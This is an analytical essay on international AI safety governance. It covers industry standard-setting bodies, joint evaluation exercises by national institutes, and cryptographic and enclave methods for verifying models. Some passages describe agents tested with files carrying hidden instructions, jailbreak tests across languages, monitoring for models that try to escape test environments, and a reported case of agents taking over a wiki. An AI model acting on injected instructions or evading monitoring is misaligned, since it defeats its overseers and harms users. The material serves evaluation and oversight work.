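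*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, is the source of that last detail and also describes SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing, but the division of work between CAISI and SAFA was unsettled. Possible scientific advisers included METR founder Beth Barnes, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. METR already evaluates all three companies' models, so appointing her would bring rare knowledge but also create an awkward overlap of roles.

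SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA works largely because it has legal backing. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, it can fine them or bar them from the business, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. SAFA as reported would have no supervisor and its membership would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked an audit could presumably leave. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation.

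The companies had not announced a launch by early December. OpenAI has meanwhile backed other projects, including Appia, which is meant to create a shared technical language so that national and international institutions can trust one another's assessments (OpenAI, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). OpenAI has also endorsed two California bills, one to designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks and one to register AI auditors and set rules for their independence. Both had passed the legislature when Lehane wrote in September. The bills would bring in a public authority, which SAFA currently lacks.

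### OpenAI's call for international standards

On September 21, two days before Altman spoke to the UN Security Council, OpenAI published a proposal for international standards. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together, common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, and US leadership. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described the proposal as a call for a coalition, and Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, related it to recent talks between the US and China.

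A main concern of the proposal is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Common measurements would help because each company currently judges its own progress. Khan's objection to OpenAI's June framework also applies, because there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and a duty to track it can't bind anyone until somebody develops one. American leadership is also hard to arrange while the White House leaves the first step to the companies.

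Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* responds to an earlier proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a US-led body. It calls the offer "obviously self-serving" but still recommends that governments accept it, provided they make the standards enforceable and extend them beyond the risks the companies chose. That seems a sensible way to treat OpenAI's version too, because a company's motive for proposing a measurement matters less once someone else can carry it out.

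### What smaller developers fear

Developers of open-source models worry that SAFA would become a barrier to entry. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be included in the first round of evaluations, but SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models are evaluated later. The leading companies would therefore help decide when a rival has to be tested, under rules the rival may have had no part in writing.

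OpenAI argues that frontier rules should apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories and leave startups alone. Khan finds this protection "asserted rather than engineered". Audits and evaluations would become a barrier when a small company reaches the frontier, and the size of that barrier depends on where the threshold is and who pays. For example, a $5 million evaluation would cost a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion 0.025% of that revenue, but it would cost one with $50 million 10%. A fund that charges members in proportion to revenue would remove most of the difference. Giving smaller developers votes on the threshold would address the concern about where it is set, although they would have their own reasons to set it high.

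### Rewriting a vague clause

A standard is useless if nobody can measure what it requires, even if a fair committee wrote it. Khan points out that OpenAI's June framework ties evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term, and that loss of control has no accepted test. Agreeing on definitions can take years. The US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later had still not settled which incidents the law covers.

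Lehane's September article contains a requirement of this kind. He writes that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". As a clause in a standard, it might read:

> Developers shall monitor frontier models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place.

Two companies could both claim to comply with the clause even if one reviewed every action its agents take and the other reviewed one session in a thousand. The clause doesn't define "misaligned" or "effective", or specify who judges the demonstration, so an assessor who disagreed with a developer would have no wording to cite.

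Here is a testable version, with invented numbers:

> Whenever a frontier model can run code during a test, the developer's monitoring shall alert a responsible employee within 15 minutes if the model tries to reach a system outside the test environment. An accredited assessor whom the developer did not choose shall stage 300 such attempts, using at least 30 different methods that the developer has not seen. The monitoring passes if it catches at least 292 of the attempts within 15 minutes and raises false alarms in no more than 1% of ordinary sessions.

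The pass mark of 292 comes from a decision that the monitoring should catch at least 95% of attempts in the long run. If the attempts are independent, a system that catches exactly 95% has only about a 3% chance of passing, while one that catches 99% will almost always pass. A smaller test would be much less reliable. With 20 attempts, a system that misses one in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. False alarms are limited because a system could otherwise catch every attempt by raising an alert every minute, which would make it useless.

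The clause now meets the main criteria that the European Commission uses to review harmonised standards. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. Everyone can read the threshold, the method and the number of attempts caught, but only the assessor sees the staged attempts beforehand, for the same reason that testers keep benchmark questions secret.

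Because the new clause is so specific, it does not cover a model that sabotages its own research task or deceives a user without trying to leave the test environment. It may also reward monitoring that works on staged attempts but fails when a model tries a new method, which is why the assessor needs fresh methods for every round. Deleting the broad duty altogether would therefore be a mistake. A law can keep the general obligation to control a model, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, while the standard supplies tests for the parts that people know how to measure.

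Assessors could work for private firms or for the government. OpenAI's framework assumes a market of private assessors that would have to be built almost from nothing. Khan argues that with roughly five frontier developers to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than private assessors. The team would need enough staff to keep up with every release, because under OpenAI's plan a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

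## How national institutes cooperate across borders

A developer that sells worldwide may face the same test in several countries. The results are of little use if assessors in London and Singapore count different numbers of failures in the same model. Government institutes have already had this problem with much simpler tests than the staged escape attempts described above. They work on it through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

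### The network and its change of name

The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became coordinator. In that role, the UK has mainly led the work of turning points of agreement into written guidance in 2026.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name change reflects the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. On this reading, the new name describes what the members do together. The network's first joint test, held under the old name, gives this reading some support because it mostly covered school mathematics and reading comprehension.

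The network's change of name can also be read as political. The UK had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name that June. NIST lists the aims of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The US did not take part in the network's joint test in July 2025, but it later hosted the meeting where the network changed its name. A neutral name may have helped to keep the US, which has the most frontier developers, involved in the network, though no member has said so.

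Both readings are probably partly right. The practical cost is that "measurement" gives members no particular reason to study dangerous abilities before useful ones.

### Why the same test gave different scores

The network has published three joint tests.

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One larger closed model and one smaller open-weight model for the fraud and leak tasks, both unnamed |
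| Languages | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9, for the fraud and leak tasks |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading, multilingual knowledge | Handling of harmful requests | Agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information; hacking |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Singapore and the UK, with tests or variations by Australia, France, South Korea and the EU |

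In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the US measured 96.4% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both institutes had used the same worked examples in their prompts. After comparing code and transcripts, the teams traced the differences to how long the software let the model reason and how the software picked out the final answer. A model can solve a problem correctly and still get no credit if the software stops it too early or picks out the wrong number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, or about 83 more correct answers on the benchmark's 1,319 questions.

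On a reading test called SQuAD2.0, the gap had a different cause. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the American score was closer to the best the model could do, while the other two were closer to what a casual user would get.

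Either kind of difference could change a regulatory decision. If a law applied to models that scored above 80 on a similar test of hacking ability, this model would fall under the law when tested with the American setup but not with the British one.

### What the later tests found

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The rates were usually slightly lower in other languages than in English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half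 of these prompts acceptably.

The exercise also compared human graders with an "AI judge", a language model that grades another model's responses. They disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal concerns but explained what the sample would need. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human grader did not. Since most languages were within 10 to 15 percentage points of English, an AI judge that disagrees with human graders this often can't reliably show on its own whether a safeguard is weaker in Japanese.

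Translation also raised problems. A prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test misuse, but the Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada. The results are only indicative, because each language was tested in a single run and most had few graders.

In the third exercise, the models acted as agents and could use simulated tools such as email. According to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed only by refusing. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. In these tasks, the agent failed if it obeyed the hidden instructions or refused the user's legitimate request. If refusing legitimate requests didn't count as failure,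 an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The members didn't need to exchange any company's secrets for the first two exercises, because anyone can download the models. These exercises show that institutes can agree on methods, but they are weak evidence that ten governments could handle an unreleased model together.

### The principles of early 2026 and the July guidance

In February 2026 the network published a list of points its members agree on. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises them. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and choose whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report the uncertainty in their results and consider different languages. Following several of these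 points would have prevented the confusion in the first exercise.

The members left other questions open, including whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, how to test a whole product instead of just the model, and what information evaluators should share. Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators share as much as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold jailbreak techniques and test data on weapons or hacking, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

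The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document is for independent evaluators who run existing tests that software or an AI judge can grade. Its most specific advice is to divide a test's questions into three separate groups. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to improve their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the prompt until it suited the scored questions, and the score would overstate the model's ability.

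This works well for a large test but badly for a small one. With 1,000 questions, the final group would have 200 to 300. With the 40 hacking challenges that the US and UK used on OpenAI's o1, it would have only 8 to 12, so one lucky success would raise the score by about ten percentage points. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb.

It also tells evaluators to check AI judges against human graders, keep full records of each run, and look for models that cheat by finding the answers online. But it excludes attacks on safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These areas matter most for jailbreaks and incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The network plans to work on agents next. The document doesn't bind members or evaluators, so anyone who ignores it loses only credibility, and only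 if others can see how they ran the test.

### What the UK and US institutes should share

The British and American institutes know far more about unreleased models than the other members do. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, March 2025) proposes a way to decide what they should pass on. If sharing a piece of information would be useful, an institute should then ask whether it is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

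If the answer to both is no, the institute shares the information by default. This tier includes evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an incident. If the risks are unclear, as with early research results and detailed test methods, the institute decides case by case whether to share. The high-trust tier holds information that is clearly risky to share, such as the results of testing a model before its release. An institute would keep this from the network but might give it to a close ally.

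The table shows how the scheme would treat four examples. The placement of dangerous prompts is an inference, because the proposal doesn't discuss them as a separate category.

| Item | Tier | Reason | What the institute could still share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A general method for scoring answers | Default | A leak would do no harm | Everything, including the code |
| An unreleased model's hacking score | High trust until release, then case by case | It may reveal a product and tell thieves what is worth stealing | The type of test used |
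| A set of prompts that extract weapons advice | High trust while they work | A thief could use them at once | The subject, the number of prompts and how they were graded |
| A developer's training recipe | High trust | It is a trade secret and would help rivals build stronger models | Usually nothing without the developer's consent |

The first row would change if the method included detailed techniques for eliciting dangerous abilities from a model, because Thurnherr puts such methods in the case-by-case tier.

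Limiting the most sensitive tier to a few allies makes sense because every extra recipient is another possible source of leaks. If each institute had an independent 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. The British and American institutes worked this way when they jointly tested o1.

The scheme's weakness is that it treats a company's displeasure as a risk alongside theft and misuse. Thurnherr is cautious even about sharing evaluation results after a model's release, partly because this could damage relations with the developer. That caution is realistic while the institutes depend on voluntary access, but it could also keep an unflattering result from other governments when a leak would endanger nobody. Each time an institute withholds something, it could record whether it did so to prevent theft or misuse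 or to avoid displeasing the company. The scheme also has no penalties, so if a member leaked something, the others could do little except stop sharing with it.

### Company consent and pressure from Washington

The UK AISI can't legally compel a company to provide a model, so its access is insecure. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers while making it available to some American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and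 Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the restriction lasted 17 days, counting from the first public report.

The official's reason has some merit, because early access does help defenders. But giving a small team of British government testers access is much less risky than a general release, and the same team has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. Holding the model back from them meant that American organisations were already using it without the benefit of anything the testers might have found.

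It is unclear whether this could happen again. Two days after the reported reversal, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished US pre-release framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The October decision may be a lasting rule or a one-off exception, and the White House could settle this by publicly stating which it is.

Export controls would hinder cooperation more than a request would, because a company that ignores them breaks the law. The June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's latest models presumably covered foreign officials too. American controls can also apply within the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor may legally count as an export. A standing licence for named institutes would let testing continue during such a ban.

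Classification also limits cooperation, because most foreign institutes can't repeat the classified American hacking tests, even though repeatability is one of the network's principles. Australia, Canada and the UK have long-standing intelligence-sharing arrangements with the US, which may make some exchanges easier. The other six members would probably have to accept a summary.

### Members with unequal roles

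Members also differ in what they can do on their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who designed and who ran the three joint testing exercises. The leading institutes ran the models in every exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running one. Kenya graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise. In the third it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, but other institutes ran them and supplied the scoring method.

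Canada, a rich country, had the same role as Kenya, so a lack of money may not explain it. The public documents don't show whether either country chose the role. Adan and colleagues note that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record.

Having one institute run everything is efficient and avoids mismatches like the one in the first exercise, but it also makes some errors harder to catch. Singapore's mistake came to light because two other teams had run the same test. If Singapore had worked alone, 89.9% might have stood as the official result. A member that only receives transcripts can find a bad translation, but it can't easily tell whether the software cut the answers short.

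In the third exercise, AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and Kenya, whose staff know Kiswahili, had no control over the judges. Adan and colleagues don't claim this arrangement caused the errors. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. This would mostly require money and computing power for open-weight models, and also the developer's consent for closed ones.

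### Channels that include China

China has some of the strongest AI developers outside the US, but it isn't in the network. It signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. In 2025, Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the national institutes. The US is unlikely to support Chinese membership in the network soon, since it says it takes part partly to counter authoritarian influence.

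China and the other countries outside the network can use three broader channels, though none of them gives access to a company's models.

| Channel | Who takes part | What participants can see | What they can't see or do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, advised by nominees of about 30 countries, including China, and several international bodies | Published research and company reports | Most internal test results; they can't demand evidence |
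| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Published evidence on non-military AI from all regions | Company secrets and classified tests; they can't inspect a developer |
| Talks between two governments | Officials, sometimes with technical advisers | Whatever either side decides to reveal | Anything the other side holds back; outsiders usually can't check what was said |

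The *International AI Safety Report* is most useful for establishing agreed facts. Its experts can compare studies from China, Europe and the US, and a government that has never tested a frontier model can learn the results of such tests. But the experts review evidence that others produced, usually months earlier.

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, which limits the influence of the US and China. The panel reports to a yearly meeting open to all UN member states, so its findings reach countries that no testing institute serves. But it has no power over companies, and the US voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

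Governments can discuss more sensitive matters in private. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries were talking about AI again in 2026. In such talks, one government could confidentially warn the other about a specific danger that would never appear in a public scientific report. But rivals would find these warnings hard to check, and each may suspect the other of exaggerating a risk to slow a competitor down.

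Thurnherr designed her default tier for the network, but it is also a reasonable place to start with China. Definitions of an incident and general methods of testing reveal little about how to build a stronger model. Sharing detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities would be much riskier. The UK may be well placed to host technical work of this kind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it could act as an "honest broker" because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower.

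Nuclear safety offers a precedent for going one step further. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, countries adopted a convention that requires a state to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The notice covers the time, place and nature of the accident, but not secret details of the reactor's design. China, Russia and the US are all parties. A similar agreement for AI could require a government to warn another when it learns that a model has entered computer systems in the other's country, as when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki.

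The comparison with nuclear safety is weaker when it comes to detecting what other countries hide. Workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident, so a government that hides a large release of radiation can expect its neighbours to notice. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign server may leave no sign of who sent it, and a dangerous test result that stays inside a company leaves no trace abroad.

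## Ways to prove or pool information without revealing secrets

A company that refuses to publish a document can still let somebody check it or release one fact from it. Organisations have long done this with rules about who may read what. Cryptography can replace some of the trust that such rules require, and several groups tried it on AI models in 2026.

### Labels, redactions and intermediaries

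The simplest approach is to give different readers different versions of the same information. The public might get a one-page summary of a test, while vetted researchers get the method and a regulator gets the full results. Thurnherr's three tiers for government institutes follow the same principle.

Security teams share a standard way to mark these limits, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The sender labels a warning with a colour to show how far recipients may share it. FIRST (2022), an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version, which has four labels and a stricter form of one. The AI examples below are invented.

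| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A warning that an intruder may still be inside one company's network |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A working jailbreak that the recipient's engineers have to block |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients who need it | Advice to business customers to switch off a feature |
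| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community | A description of how attackers disguise their requests |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A notice that the developer has fixed the flaw |

The strictest label, RED, can be less safe than a looser one, because an engineer who receives a jailbreak under it can't show it to the colleague who maintains the filter. CERT NZ's *traffic light protocol*, a New Zealand government guide, recommends AMBER+STRICT when recipients need support to act on the information. The guide also lists harm to an organisation's reputation as a reason for using either label, so recipients can't tell from the label whether the sender fears attackers or embarrassment.

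Labels can also cause misunderstandings when their meanings change. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the previous version of TLP had no AMBER+STRICT, and AMBER kept information within the participants' organisations. A sender who still uses the old meaning could be surprised when a recipient warns its customers, which AMBER now allows.

According to INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from Spain's cybersecurity institute, recipients should consult the author before sharing information more widely than its label allows. But the label can't technically prevent someone from forwarding a RED message, and the sender may never find out. TLP also doesn't limit how recipients use the information, so it couldn't replace the Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses.

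Redactions are easier to trust when an independent reviewer can compare them with the original. California and New York already require developers to explain what they remove from published documents, but readers can't check the explanations. Suppose a developer blacks out 40 passages for security reasons, and a reviewer with the full text finds that six of them only hide a missed deadline. The reviewer could restore those six passages, or at least publish how many were unjustified, without helping an attacker.

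Delayed publication suits information that only needs to stay secret for a limited time. A developer could promise to publish its account of a jailbreak 90 days after fixing it, but it might quietly edit the account in the meantime.

A trusted intermediary can handle cases that no rule covers, because a person can judge which details matter. NASA's analysts do this for pilots, and METR does it to some extent for AI developers. But participants have to trust the intermediary's discretion and competence.

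### Structured transparency

People often reveal more than they need to because the useful fact is bundled with other information. For instance, a developer might have to hand over a model to confirm that it passed a test. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into five parts and compares each to a feature of a letter. The right-hand column applies this framework to three companies that want to publish their combined number of incidents.

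| Part | In a letter | In a pooled incident count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input privacy | The envelope | Nobody sees another company's count |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the text | Nobody can work back from the total to one company |
| Input verification | The signature | Each count is genuine |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The total is the correct sum |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | No company can change the rules alone |

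The parts can conflict, because information is harder to check when nobody is allowed to see it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) argues that the right tools could let small organisations audit information they cannot access. Input verification is probably the hardest part for safety information, and the tools below differ greatly in how much they help with it.

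### Cryptographic commitments

A commitment lets a developer prove later that it hasn't changed a document. The developer adds a long random number to the document and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches it. The developer publishes the fingerprint immediately, then releases the document and the random number on an agreed date. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one.

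The random number matters when the secret is short. If a company committed to an incident count between 0 and 99 without adding a random number, a rival could compute all 100 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

A commitment proves that the developer had a specific text on a given date, but not that the text was true. A developer could also commit to two versions of a risk assessment, one flattering and one not, and later reveal whichever suited it. Whoever runs a register of safety studies would therefore need to number each commitment and require an explanation for any that is never revealed. Evaluators can likewise commit to their questions before a test, so that the developer can later confirm that they didn't swap in harder ones.

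### Adding up incidents that nobody reveals

Secure aggregation produces a total without revealing the individual numbers, even to the person who adds them up. Suppose companies A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 incidents last year. Each pair agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. A and B draw 31, A and C draw 58, and B and C draw 12. Within each pair, the company that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100, so B's −12 becomes 88.

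| Company | Incidents | Masks | Result | Number sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | + 31 + 58 | 93 | 93 |
| B | 7 | − 31 + 12 | −12 | 88 |
| C | 2 | − 58 − 12 | −68 | 32 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 13 | 213, which leaves 13 |

Each mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel:

(4 + 31 + 58) + (7 − 31 + 12) + (2 − 58 − 12) = 4 + 7 + 2 = 13

The collector sees only 93, 88 and 32. It learns nothing about A from the 93 alone, because A's masks could have added up to anything. If A had had 50 incidents and masks totaling 43, it would also have sent 93.

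The companies must choose a modulus larger than any plausible total, since 113 incidents would also leave 13. Every company also has to take part until the end. If C drops out after the companies have drawn their masks, A's and B's numbers leave 81 instead of 11, because the masks they share with C remain in the sum. Practical systems let the remaining participants reconstruct the missing masks.

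Even when the method works perfectly, the total reveals some information about the inputs. A can subtract its own 4 from 13 and learn that B and C had 9 between them. If A and B collude, they can subtract 4 and 7 and learn that C had 2. They don't have to wait for the total, because they know both of C's masks and can remove them from the number C sent: 32 + 58 + 12 = 102, which leaves 2. More participants would make collusion harder. Adding random noise to the total would protect each company better, but noise large enough to hide B's 7 would make a total of 13 almost meaningless.

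Masking doesn't reveal a false count, because the masked number looks just as random either way. If B claims 1 incident instead of 7, it sends 82 instead of 88, the three numbers add up to 207, and the published total is 7 instead of 13.

An auditor could check B without learning exactly how many incidents A and C each had. B would show the auditor its count and its masks, A and C would each confirm the mask they share with B, and the auditor would recompute the number B sent. The auditor would then compare the count with B's incident log, an ordinary inspection that works only if the log is complete.

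OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, is already helping the national statistical agencies of the US, Canada and Italy to jointly analyse data that they can't hand over, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). AI developers pooling incident data would need a much simpler calculation, but they would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

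### How secure hardware hides a model and a test from each other

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's interface reveals the questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for private audits protect only the model's owner and leave the evaluator's tests visible. Secure hardware can protect both sides by running the test in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

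1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory, so the computer's operator can't read it.
3. The chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software and signs the result. This signed statement is an attestation.
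4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprints with the software they approved. Only then do they send in the model and the questions, over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it. Then it shuts down.

A developer may also not want an evaluator to read the code that runs its model. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets each side black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an approved list. Those functions do things like adding two arrays and can't send data out.

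The attestation shows which software ran, and the encryption keeps the inputs private. Both guarantees fail if the computer's operator and the chip's manufacturer work together. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that such hardware typically gives limited protection against a sophisticated attacker who can physically reach the chip.

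### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds of that, about 4%. The participants, who were all on one call, spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

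In the 2026 pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditing group, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

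MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI graded the responses itself, took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. The technology didn't prevent publication, because the parties choose who receives the result.

The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design intends. Running the model entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders can't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written by three Google DeepMind employees, states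 that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true, but Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. An evaluator that distrusted Google would want a different company's cloud, or at least an outside verifier.

Computing power was a minor obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA measurements that put the extra load below 5%, and they name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. NCC Group (2025) assigned ten consultants and 100 person-days to a security review of a similar system, Google's Private AI Compute, which handles users' data on protected hardware. That review did not cover the underlying confidential-computing platform. Standard agreements and reusable, pre-approved code would reduce the legal and review work. NIST has its own collaboration with OpenMined, which is meant to inform voluntary standards for this kind of evaluation.

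The method also has to work on bigger models. Flash Lite fitted on one graphics chip, but the largest models need many. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An AI developer could use one to show that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. When the model answers a request, the developer translates the calculation into equations and proves that they hold for the committed weights.

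A verifier can check a very large calculation quickly by testing it at random points. For example, two different quadratic formulas give the same result for at most two values of *x*. If a developer falsely claims that two formulas are identical, testing them at one value chosen at random from a million will show that the claim is false at least 99.9998% of the time. The developer hides the intermediate numbers with random masks, much as the three companies hid their incident counts.

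These proofs used to be impractically slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, which generated proofs for Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick on a single graphics chip. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a proof is about 19 megabytes and a user can check it in roughly 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The same article reports that a previous open-source system needed 93.6 gigabytes and nearly 18 hours of checking for the same model, though the tasks and hardware differed.

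*Sable* (2026) compares such systems by proving time per parameter per token. By that measure, FlashProve is about 54 times faster than zkLLM. However, some of the gain comes from newer hardware, and the comparison counts only the parameters that FlashProve's model uses for each token.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing the answer itself. Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but a developer that proved one answer in a thousand would increase its computing costs by only 7% to 9.5%. An outsider would have to choose which answers to prove after the developer had committed to all of them. Otherwise the developer could run the real model only when it expected a check.

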